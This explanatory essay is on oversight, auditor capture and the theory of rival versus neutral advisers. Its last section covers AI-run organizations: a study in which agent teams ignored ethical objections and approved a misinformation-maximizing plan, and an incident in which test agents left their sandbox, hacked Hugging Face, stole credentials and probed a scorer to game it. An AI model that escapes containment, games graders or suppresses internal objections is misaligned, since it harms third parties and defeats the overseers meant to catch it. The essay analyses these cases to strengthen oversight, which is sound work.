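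Removing an oversight office's director, cutting its budget or restricting its access is fairly easy to see. A secret payment to the overseer is harder to detect, because the office keeps its director, budget and access but reports less than it knows. The economist Jean Tirole modeled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) with a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it, and the agent can pay her to hide it.

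Suppose a ministry needs a road. The contractor's cost is either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and only he knows which. Without other information, the ministry has to pay 100 to be sure of getting the road, so a low-cost contractor makes a profit of 40. The ministry therefore hires an inspector on a fixed salary. When costs are low, she finds proof half the time, and the ministry then pays only 60. An honest inspector saves the ministry 40 in one case out of four, or 10 on average.

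But when she finds proof, the contractor would pay up to 40 to stop her reporting it. She earns nothing extra for the report, so even a small bribe is enough. The ministry then saves nothing and still pays her salary. It can't easily tell that anything is wrong, because an honest inspector would also find no proof three times out of four.

To prevent this, the ministry must offer the inspector at least 40 for proof, which is as much as the contractor would pay to suppress it. It then pays 60 for the road and 40 to her, 100 in total, the same as it paid without an inspector. It can recover the money by cutting her salary by 10, the average value of the reward, but only if she is willing to swap a certain 10 for a one-in-four chance of 40. Tirole assumes that supervisors dislike this kind of risk, so she would want extra pay to accept it, and honest reports cost the principal more than if nobody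 could be bribed.

One cheaper way to protect the report is to make bribes inefficient. Suppose the contractor has to disguise the bribe as a consulting job after the inspector retires, and the 40 it spends is worth only 24 to her. A reward of 24 is then enough, so the ministry pays 84 in total and saves 16 each time she finds proof. This is an argument for banning inspectors from later working for the body they oversaw, even if some get around the ban.

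The ministry can also reduce what the contractor gains by lying about his costs. If it orders only half the road from a contractor who claims high costs, a false claim earns him 20 instead of 40, so he would pay at most 20 to keep it from being exposed. But when costs really are high, the ministry gets too little road.

Rewarding an inspector for bad news is safe in the model because she cannot invent it. When inspectors can invent bad news, a reward encourages false accusations. The Gujarat pollution experiment avoided this problem by paying auditors a bonus for readings that matched a second measurement, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

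The payments that weaken a channel may be legal. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, Andersen took a partner who had objected to Enron's accounting off its work for the company, after Enron complained about him. Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen had a lot to lose by speaking up, and Enron's shareholders offered it no comparable reward for telling the truth, though this does not prove that the fees bought its silence. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

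### Do the usual safeguards work?

Long terms protect a person already in office. Gene Dodaro, the US comptroller general, served out his term as head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) despite its findings that the administration had illegally withheld funds. He also turned away a team from Elon Musk's cost-cutting project that wanted to work on shrinking GAO. But a long term also gives politicians more to gain from controlling each appointment. A comptroller general confirmed in December 2026 could serve until 2041, under presidents and Congresses that had no part in the choice. In Hungary, nine-year terms gave no protection once parliament was willing to replace the whole body.

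Shared appointment works only if those who share it are independent of each other. A commission with six members from the president's party can approve his choice without the votes of the other four. Congress could require support from some members of each party, though either side might then block every candidate. In Israel, the parliament elects the state comptroller by secret ballot, which is meant to free members from party pressure. Israel National News' *In Depth* (2026) describes how several members of the governing coalition revealed their votes in June 2026, when the coalition's candidate won by 61 to 57. The Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered another vote, but the speaker did not schedule one, and the country had no comptroller for nearly five months, until a newly elected parliament gave the other candidate 106 votes.

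A channel's budget is safer when more than one body has to agree to cut it. The House's proposal to halve GAO's budget failed partly because the Senate also had to pass the spending law. Hungary's parliament, by contrast, has only one chamber, and one party controlled it. A guarantee of several years' funding would help against a temporary majority, but a determined majority can repeal the guarantee.

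Publishing its findings by default has probably helped GAO more than any other safeguard. OMB could attack the impoundment findings but could not keep them from Congress, the press or a future court. Publication would not have helped in the Cheney case, where GAO lacked the records, and it does not help when an overseer hides a finding before anyone else sees it. Sending raw evidence straight to the principal protects better against bribery. If the inspector's measurements went to the ministry automatically, no one could bribe her to withhold them.

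### When the principal does not defend its own channel

All of these safeguards need someone to enforce them, and that usually has to be the principal. GAO, for example, works for Congress but cannot make senators follow its views. In May 2025, Senate Republicans ignored GAO's view that they could not use a simple majority to cancel California's permission to set its own pollution standards. John Barrasso, a member of their leadership, said that GAO "has no authority."

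Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that members of Congress are mostly loyal to their party, although the American constitution assumes they will defend Congress against the president. In their view, the two branches compete strongly only when different parties control them. Goldsmith suggests that some Republican senators may accept a weaker GAO because they want the spending cuts or expect an advantage over Democrats. Others sincerely think GAO is biased, or that the impoundment law is unconstitutional.

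A principal is entitled to decide that it no longer wants a source of information, but the majority making that decision is only part of Congress and may be gone in a few weeks. GAO also serves the minority and later Congresses. In practice, the safeguards may help by slowing a majority down. Ueland's nomination had to pass a committee and then wait for the full Senate, which gave Tillis a chance to hold it up and former GAO staff time to organize.

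The delay helps only if the next majority behaves differently. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to return to the bipartisan search in January. Trump would still choose the nominee, and if he and the Senate cannot agree, GAO will continue under an acting head.

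## Is it better to consult one neutral adviser or several rival ones?

Opponents of a single independent office have only one target to attack. A principal could instead listen to several advisers who want different things, and count on each of them to expose what the others leave out. Courts and many cabinets work this way. These advisers are *advocates*, who gain if the principal decides one particular way. A *neutral adviser*, which CBO tries to be, has no stake in what the principal decides.

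Economists have compared the two arrangements since the 1980s. Which one is better depends largely on whether the advisers can prove what they say, can only assert it, or still have to find evidence.

### When advisers can prove what they say

Suppose an agency has tried a job-training program in ten towns, and it worked in six. The agency wants to expand the program. It can withhold a town's results but cannot forge them, so it publishes the six good ones. A naive legislature concludes that the program always works. A more careful legislature knows that there were ten trials and that the agency wants to expand, so it assumes that the missing results are bad and learns the truth from the agency alone.

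Suppose a taxpayers' association also has all ten results and wants to close the program. It publishes the four failures, so even the naive legislature sees all ten results. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) reached both conclusions in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Competition may be unnecessary if the principal is sophisticated and well informed about the facts at issue and the advisers' preferences. If the principal is neither, competition can make up for it, provided the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Roughly, this means that whenever the principal is about to make a mistake, someone who has the evidence to correct it would gain by producing it.

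Two advisers can be rivals without meeting this condition. Two contractors competing to run the training program will publish each other's failures, but neither will publish a study showing that the towns don't need the program, because both would lose the work. Milgrom and Roberts find that in cases like this, the principal may need skepticism as well as competition.

### When advisers can only assert it

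Getting the truth from cheap talk is harder, because an adviser can't refute a rival's false claim by producing a document. Suppose again that an agency knows the right funding level, between 0 and 1, and wants 1/20 more than that. If the legislature asks only the agency, the agency can credibly report only a rough range. The legislature would like *full revelation*, in which it learns everything the advisers know that bears on the decision.

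Krishna and Morgan proved that adding a second adviser who also wants more money does not help if the two speak in turn and in public. In one of their examples, the first adviser wants a level above the right one by 1/40 of the possible range, and the second wants 1/9 of the range more. The first adviser alone could tell the legislature which of four intervals contains the right level, and the longest interval covers 40% of the range. When both speak, one possible outcome also has four intervals, but the top one covers about two-thirds of the range, and the legislature's expected loss is three times as large. The legislature can avoid this by ignoring the second adviser, but it can never do better by listening to both.

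The order in which the advisers report matters a lot. Suppose the two advisers must submit their figures simultaneously, and the legislature adopts the lower one. If one adviser inflates his figure while the other tells the truth, the legislature still adopts the true figure. If he understates it, he gets less than he would by telling the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi, in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that a rule like this always makes full revelation possible when both advisers are biased in the same direction.

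The rule is fragile, though. If the right level is 0.5 and both advisers want 0.55, both can write down 0.55, and neither gains by undercutting the other. A shared habit of rounding up could produce this result without any conspiracy.

An adviser with the opposite bias is more useful. Krishna and Morgan found that when one adviser wants more than the right level and the other wants less, consulting both always helps, unless both are extremists. Two advisers who would each reveal nothing alone can together reveal the exact level over part of the range, but two opposed extremists reveal nothing even together.

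Full revelation is still impossible if each adviser speaks only once, in turn. Suppose a treasury official wants 1/20 less than the right level, and the legislature cuts the agency's request by 1/10 whenever he objects. He gains by objecting only if the agency has exaggerated, but the agency can exaggerate enough to get what it wants after the cut. When the right level is 0.5, the official would like 0.45. If the agency asks for 0.5, he gains nothing by objecting, because 0.4 is just as far from 0.45. If it asks for 0.52, he prefers 0.42 and objects. But if it asks for 0.65, he objects and the level falls to 0.55, which is exactly what the agency wants. A bigger cut doesn't help, because the agency can ask for even more.

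In their 2001 version, Krishna and Morgan let the first adviser answer the objection, which makes full revelation possible. The reply gives the legislature more information, so it can treat justified and unjustified objections differently.

Simultaneous reports can also work for advisers with opposite biases. The legislature adopts any figure that both of them name, and if they differ, it sets a level that both would hate. Ambrus and Takahashi show that this is possible whenever the two biases add up to no more than half the range. But it requires the legislature to react strangely to small disagreements. If the agency says 0.52 and the treasury official says 0.50, the obvious choice is a level close to both figures. The advisers know this, so a threat to set funding at zero would be hard to believe.

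### Decisions with several parts

Most real decisions involve more than one number, which helps the principal. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with two advisers and several things to decide, full revelation is almost always possible, even if the advisers' interests are very far from the principal's. The principal asks each adviser only about a part of the decision on which that adviser and the principal agree.

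Ambrus and Takahashi explain the idea with a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend too much on the military. Suppose the right division is 30 for education, 40 for the military and 30 for healthcare. The policymaker asks the left-wing analyst how much the military needs and the right-wing analyst how much education needs. If the right-wing analyst says 30 for education, the left-wing analyst's answer can only shift money between the military and healthcare. He has no bias between those two, so he has no reason to say anything other than 40. Likewise, if the left-wing analyst says 40, the right-wing analyst can only shift money between education and healthcare, and has no reason to say anything other than 30.

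But the method has a gap. If the right-wing analyst in the same example says that education needs 70, the two answers add up to 110, and the policymaker has only 100. Her response must not reward either analyst for causing the problem. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the possible choices are limited, as budgets are, and the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no response deters both advisers from misreporting. They also consider principals who respond to two nearly identical reports with a decision close to both, as most people would. For many two-part decisions, full revelation is then impossible however small the biases are, unless both point the same way. Even advisers with large biases still convey some information, as long as the biases don't point in exactly opposite directions.

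Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version in the laboratory. The state had two dimensions, left or right and up or down, and the payoffs gave each of two senders a reason to be honest about one of them. Receivers generally identified the true state more often with two senders than with one. Senders were much more honest when each could speak only about his own dimension, and receivers then followed the advice almost every time. Senders were less honest when their messages could combine into a state that did not exist.

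In a separate experiment that Lai and colleagues discuss, Vespa and Wilson (2014) used a larger set of possible states. Receivers sometimes learned the full truth, but usually senders exaggerated and receivers learned only part of it. A principal with two biased advisers would probably do better to ask each a narrow question than to ask both for a recommendation.

### When somebody still has to find the evidence

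The advisers discussed so far already know the answer. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) considers advisers who start out knowing no more than the principal. They publicly choose what to study, and can withhold the results but not falsify them. Under these conditions, more competition tends to produce more information, because an adviser who dislikes what the principal is about to conclude can run another study, and his rivals cannot undo what the principal learns from it.

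*Competition in Persuasion*, which the same two economists published in 2017, shows that this holds if each adviser can, on his own, add any information that the advisers could produce together, but not in general. Suppose two firms each hold half of a dataset, and neither half is informative alone. A firm that expects its rival to withhold its half has no reason to share its own. The two might reveal more if they worked together.

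*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best-known argument for hiring rivals, which concerns advisers' effort. It starts from the premise, restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), that a decision is often easier to write into a contract than the quality of the evidence behind it. The principal therefore has to pay advisers according to what it decides.

Suppose a ministry is considering whether to expand a hospital, close it, or leave it alone. An adviser can search for evidence for expansion and for evidence for closure. Each search takes effort he values at 1 and succeeds 40 percent of the time, independently of the other. If the ministry sees evidence for only one side, it follows that evidence. If it sees evidence for both sides or neither, it leaves the hospital alone. It pays the adviser 10 if it expands or closes the hospital, and nothing otherwise.

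Suppose he first looks for evidence in favor of expansion and finds it. If he stops there, he gets 10. If he also looks for evidence in favor of closure, he pays 1 and has a 40 percent chance of finding it, which would cancel out his first discovery and lose him the reward. Continuing would leave him with 5 on average (a 60 percent chance of 10, minus the 1 he pays), so he stops. In 16 percent of cases, both searches would have succeeded, and the ministry changes a hospital that it should have left alone.

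The ministry can't fix this by also paying him when nothing changes. To keep him searching after a first success, it would have to pay at least 12.5 for the status quo, which is more than it pays for a change, so he would earn the most by not searching at all.

The ministry can solve the problem by hiring two advocates, one to argue for expansion and one for closure, and paying each only if the decision goes her way. When both search, each wins 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a reward of about 4.17 is enough to cover her effort. Both therefore search, and the ministry sees the evidence on both sides for no more than the cost of finding it.

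Beniers and colleagues found a complication when two advocates search over a longer period. If one finds something early, the other gives up, because the best she can still achieve is to keep the status quo, which pays her nothing. The ministry then has to pay advocates when the status quo is kept too, and some of that money goes to advocates who did very little. Having them work in turn reduces this waste, because the ministry can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. But working in turn either takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Many European governments budget in a similar way: spending ministries argue for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

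The argument for advocates is weaker where a principal can pay for good evidence directly. The Gujarat researchers, for example, paid pollution auditors a bonus for accuracy and did not need to hire opposing auditors to argue over whether a plant was clean.

### What the results take for granted

Each of these results depends on assumptions about what the advisers know and how well the principal understands them.

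| Setting | What the advisers know | What the principal must know about their biases |
|---|---|---|
| Provable evidence, naive principal | Each holds the evidence that helps his side | Nothing, if their interests are opposed enough |
| Cheap talk on one question | Both know the exact answer | The size and direction of each bias |
| Cheap talk on several questions | Both know all the answers | Where each adviser agrees with the principal |
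| Advisers choose what to study | No more than the principal at first | What each adviser wants |
| Advisers search for evidence | Nothing at first | The principal creates the biases through the pay it offers |

The answer can change if the principal does not know the advisers' biases. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç 2022) models two advisers who each know part of the answer. Each may be moderately or extremely biased, and only he knows which. A principal who is worried enough about extreme advisers may then do better with one adviser than with two. Adding a second adviser can do harm if it changes the advice the first one gives.

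All of the models assume that advisers make no side deals, and most of the results depend on that assumption. If the taxpayers' association accepted a grant from the agency and kept quiet about the four failures, the naive legislature would be no better informed than it was without the association. In the hospital example, if the advocate for closure agrees not to search, the other advocate's chance of winning rises from 24 to 40 percent, and the two can share a gain of about 0.67. The ministry might not notice, because a search that finds nothing looks the same as no search. Rivals are harder to bribe than a single inspector, since an outsider has to pay both, but they may also have reasons to make a deal with each other.

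### The case for one neutral adviser

In the basic model of cheap talk, an unbiased adviser tells the principal everything, and no arrangement of rivals can improve on that. One neutral adviser also costs less than several rivals. In Krishna and Morgan's model, both advisers know the answer, so the second adds no knowledge, and the principal pays for him only because it distrusts the first.

Advocates also spend effort on things that don't help the principal. They choose favorable examples, hide unfavorable ones and attack each other's work. A principal who averages the two sides' claims makes this worse by rewarding exaggeration. If the right funding level is 0.5 and critics of the agency honestly say so, the agency can claim 0.9 and get 0.7. The critics will learn to say 0.1 next time, and the legislature will choose the right level only if both sides exaggerate equally.

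The principal has to judge the rival advisers' claims, even though it hired them because it doesn't know the subject. Milgrom and Roberts's naive legislature does well because the results from the ten towns need no interpretation. If the two sides disagreed about whether the trials had used the right statistical method, the legislature might believe the better speaker, or the side that could afford more experts. A neutral office such as CBO can do much of this judging for the principal.

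But neutrality has its own weaknesses. An adviser who gains nothing from any decision may have little reason to look for awkward facts, and when he is wrong, nobody may have a motive to point it out. The principal also has to find a neutral adviser and keep him neutral, which the fight over GAO shows is difficult.

The choice is less stark for most legislatures than in the models. Agencies, industries and opposition parties supply advocacy unasked and pay for it themselves. A legislature usually lacks a neutral reader, so its own money probably does the most good there. But if a minister or chief executive hears only from people who work for him, they may all have the same reason to agree with him, and he may have to seek out opposing views.

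### Multiple advocacy in the White House

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the Stanford political scientist Alexander George argued that a president should organize disagreement among his advisers and hear it before he decides. George did not expect free competition among advisers to produce such a debate, because officials with larger staffs, better information or a closer friendship with the president may win arguments for those reasons.

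George therefore set three conditions. The competing advisers need roughly comparable resources, including information, analytical help, standing with the president and skill in argument. The president has to take part in the process and watch over it, and there has to be enough time for a real debate. George also wanted an official, ideally the national security adviser, to act as a *custodian* of the process, who would strengthen the weaker side, bring in advocates for options that nobody was defending, and arrange independent checks on the facts. To do this fairly, the custodian would have to stop pushing his own policies, which few national security advisers since then have been willing to do.

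One failure George wanted to prevent was a president adopting a plan whose assumptions only its supporters had examined. This happened in 1961, when the CIA planned the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and also judged its chances of success, and nobody in the discussions had both the knowledge and the motive to look for its flaws.

President Johnson's 1965 decisions on Vietnam show a different failure. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued repeatedly and in detail against sending more troops. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the administration, described in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) how Ball's colleagues made him the official devil's advocate. They invited him to state his case, felt they had heard the other side, and went on as before. Ball was sincere, but treating him as the devil's advocate made his objections easier to set aside.

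Roger Porter's *Presidential Decision Making* (1980) gives a favorable account of multiple advocacy, with President Ford's Economic Policy Board as a working example. Porter was the board's executive secretary, so he knew it well but was not a disinterested judge. The evidence on the method as a whole consists of case studies like these, which can't separate the effect of the procedure from the character of the president who chose it. A president who sets up a debate among his advisers is probably already more open to argument.

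### Team B

The most famous experiment in rival advice took place inside American intelligence. In the 1960s, the CIA had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build, and by the mid-1970s critics said it was still too optimistic. A board of outside advisers to the president proposed that outsiders use the same secret data to write a competing estimate. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

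Three outside panels covered missile accuracy, air defense and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members included Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official. The team's own report said its members were known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The team concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

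Many of the team's specific claims turned out to be wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn compares them with what later became known in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235. The team also looked for evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound. It found none, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed such a system anyway. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, concluded in 2003 that nearly all of the team's specific criticisms of the CIA were wrong, and that the team's corrections always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

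The team reasonably criticized the CIA's method, complaining that analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did and paid too little attention to what Soviet officers wrote. But an internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's estimates between 1974 and 1986 had already erred toward pessimism, overstating how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. A group of outsiders who thought the CIA was too pessimistic would have been more useful, but nobody appointed one.

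The exercise met few of the conditions in the theory. Both sides worked from the same ambiguous data, so neither could prove much. The outsiders represented a single segment of opinion, as a Senate committee complained in 1978. George would also have objected to how unevenly the two sides were matched. When they met in November 1976, the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to argue against people who had spent decades in government and universities. The official estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones, although Bush denied that Team B was the reason.

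### Israel's devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence has a small, permanent unit that argues against the organization's assessments. It was set up after October 1973, when analysts were convinced that Egypt would not attack, but Egypt and Syria attacked together. Israelis call the unit *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely."

The unit looked well designed. Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the research division of military intelligence, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected. They wrote papers against the prevailing view and sent them straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

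The unit did not prevent the surprise of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. For years, the army had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. Israeli journalists have since reported that the head of the unit questioned this view in writing in September 2023, and that his superiors did not change it. It is hard to know how much weight they should have given the warning at the time, because the unit's job is to argue that the assessment is wrong, and it would have written such a paper whether or not an attack was coming.

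Sincere dissent backed by evidence did no better. The New York Times journalists Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals intelligence service warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but told her the scenario was imaginary. She had no direct line to the government, and her warning went up through officers who already believed Hamas would not attack.

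### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments can isolate the effect of a devil's advocate better than these cases can. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the laboratory studies then available. In the basic condition, people received one expert's recommendation and the assumptions behind it. In the other two, they also received either a critique of it (devil's advocacy) or a second plan built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry).

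People made better decisions with the critique than with the expert's recommendation alone. The second plan, used in dialectical inquiry, had no such consistent advantage. Since dialectical inquiry is closer to consulting two rival advisers, this suggests that one adviser and a critic may be enough. But most of the participants were students working on artificial business problems, with no position to defend and no superior to please.

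Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), she, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which the experimenters had asked a member to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate held the view she was defending and the rest of her group knew it. In a related experiment from the same year, assigned dissent tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

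Schwenk and Nemeth do not really contradict each other, because Schwenk compared a critique with no critique, while Nemeth compared one kind of dissenter with another. They also measured different outcomes. Nemeth's groups had no correct answer to find, and more ideas do not necessarily lead to a better decision.

An adviser's sincerity should matter most when she has only her word to offer. If she objects because that is her job, her objection carries little information, since she would have made it anyway. A laboratory report or a captured document is equally informative whoever finds it, so Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates are useful even though they care only about their pay. A principal who appoints a devil's advocate should therefore ask her for evidence and give her the time and access to find it. A principal cannot appoint someone to disagree sincerely, but it can look for people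 who already disagree, let them bypass the superiors they disagree with, and make sure they don't lose their jobs for it.

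## What changes when the overseen organization is run by AI systems?

People did most of the work in every organization described so far. An overseer could interview them, and one of them might object or leak a document. In an *AI-run organization*, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the routine decisions. Such an organization produces far more than people can read. Much of its record is the AI systems' own accounts of their work. An overseer who wants all of it read has to give it to another AI system.

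AI companies are the closest to working this way. They already use large groups of *agents*, AI models that can operate a computer and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 80 percent of the company's code, and people can no longer review it as fast as it arrives, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while people still choose the direction. Anthropic thinks it is on this path.

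In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind the estimate.

The figure may be right, but Anthropic controls the records, the definition of "leading", the rater and the publication. An outsider can't tell whether Claude overstates or understates its own role. The trend is only reliable if the rater applied the same standard in both months, since a looser standard in August would also have raised the figure. Outsiders could test this with fairly little work by rating a random sample of the same projects, much like the backchecks of pollution audits in Gujarat.

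### Agents that behave worse in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether a team of agents behaves as well as one agent working alone. They gave both the same 12 tasks.

In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consulting firm. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modeled each task on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. In one task, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profit margins, goals that the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued through discriminatory loans.

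The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Teams built from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the ethics of the proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams lower on ethics, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about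 a fifth of the gap the AI grader found.

The team's division of labor seems to have caused much of the problem. A managing agent split up the task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent asked another to approve a plan that maximized misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

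A client who read only the finished proposal would probably never learn that some of the agents had objected. An overseer with access to the raw messages could have found the objections in the emails. An agent that reviews its teammates' work is a poor substitute for access to the messages, at least when it tends to run the existing tests and approve.

The result depends heavily on the model. The table shows how far the teams scored below single agents on ethics, for both Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

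| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned. All of these models are now old, and the results can't be used to predict how current ones would behave. But the study shows that testing a single agent is not enough to know how a team of them will behave.

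### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and unable to contact one another, but some got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they reached production systems and copied private code. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

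| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a test but decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service and shut the service down |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
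| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's monitoring tools worked reasonably well, raising alerts twice before the attack from records that did not depend on the agents' own accounts. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. Something similar allegedly happened at Blue Bell, where the laboratory results reached managers but not the board of directors. More monitoring would not have helped OpenAI unless someone with the authority to stop the tests had received the alerts and understood them.

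Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face found the attack independently and that its own AI was "integral" to detecting it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after another internal alert on July 19. Its staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither OpenAI nor its agents had written Hugging Face's records, and without them OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

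### Two reports on the same attack

OpenAI published its account on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own findings with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Because of an error in the test, many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

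The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents thought the site might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that many already believed no solution existed. METR's explanation is more worrying, because agents that learn to fool one scorer may be able to fool others, whereas a stolen answer helps with only one task.

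But METR could not examine OpenAI's conduct. Its agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation, as well as the earlier incidents during training. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings only from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated them as the main news. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but no outsider has confirmed that the list is complete.

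The seven tests of independence give a mixed picture of METR's review.

| Control over | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | OpenAI invited the researchers and decided how long they could stay |
| Money | METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Access to raw records | OpenAI selected and supplied the records, and added more when METR asked |
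| Choice of questions | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates |
| Expertise | METR had its own, but needed OpenAI's staff to explain the data |
| Publication | METR wrote its own report, but OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public |
| Means of checking | METR could compare messages with transcripts, but OpenAI had supplied both |

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and had about 1,300 by the end. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search the company's systems or question the model that had done most of the attacking. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

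METR had no fee to lose, but it wanted AI companies to keep inviting outsiders. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

OpenAI had kept quiet about another episode. In early September, a research group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).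 The wiki's moderators had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. OpenAI could not limit the dates of this investigation because it did not control the records.

### Reading what the agents wrote

METR's review also shows that an AI-run organization is hard to audit even when it cooperates, because it produces so much text. The agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person who spent one minute on each would need 29 working weeks. The transcripts are far longer, often many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model processes. A transcript of three million tokens has roughly 2.25 million words and would take a person 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take almost a century of full-time work.

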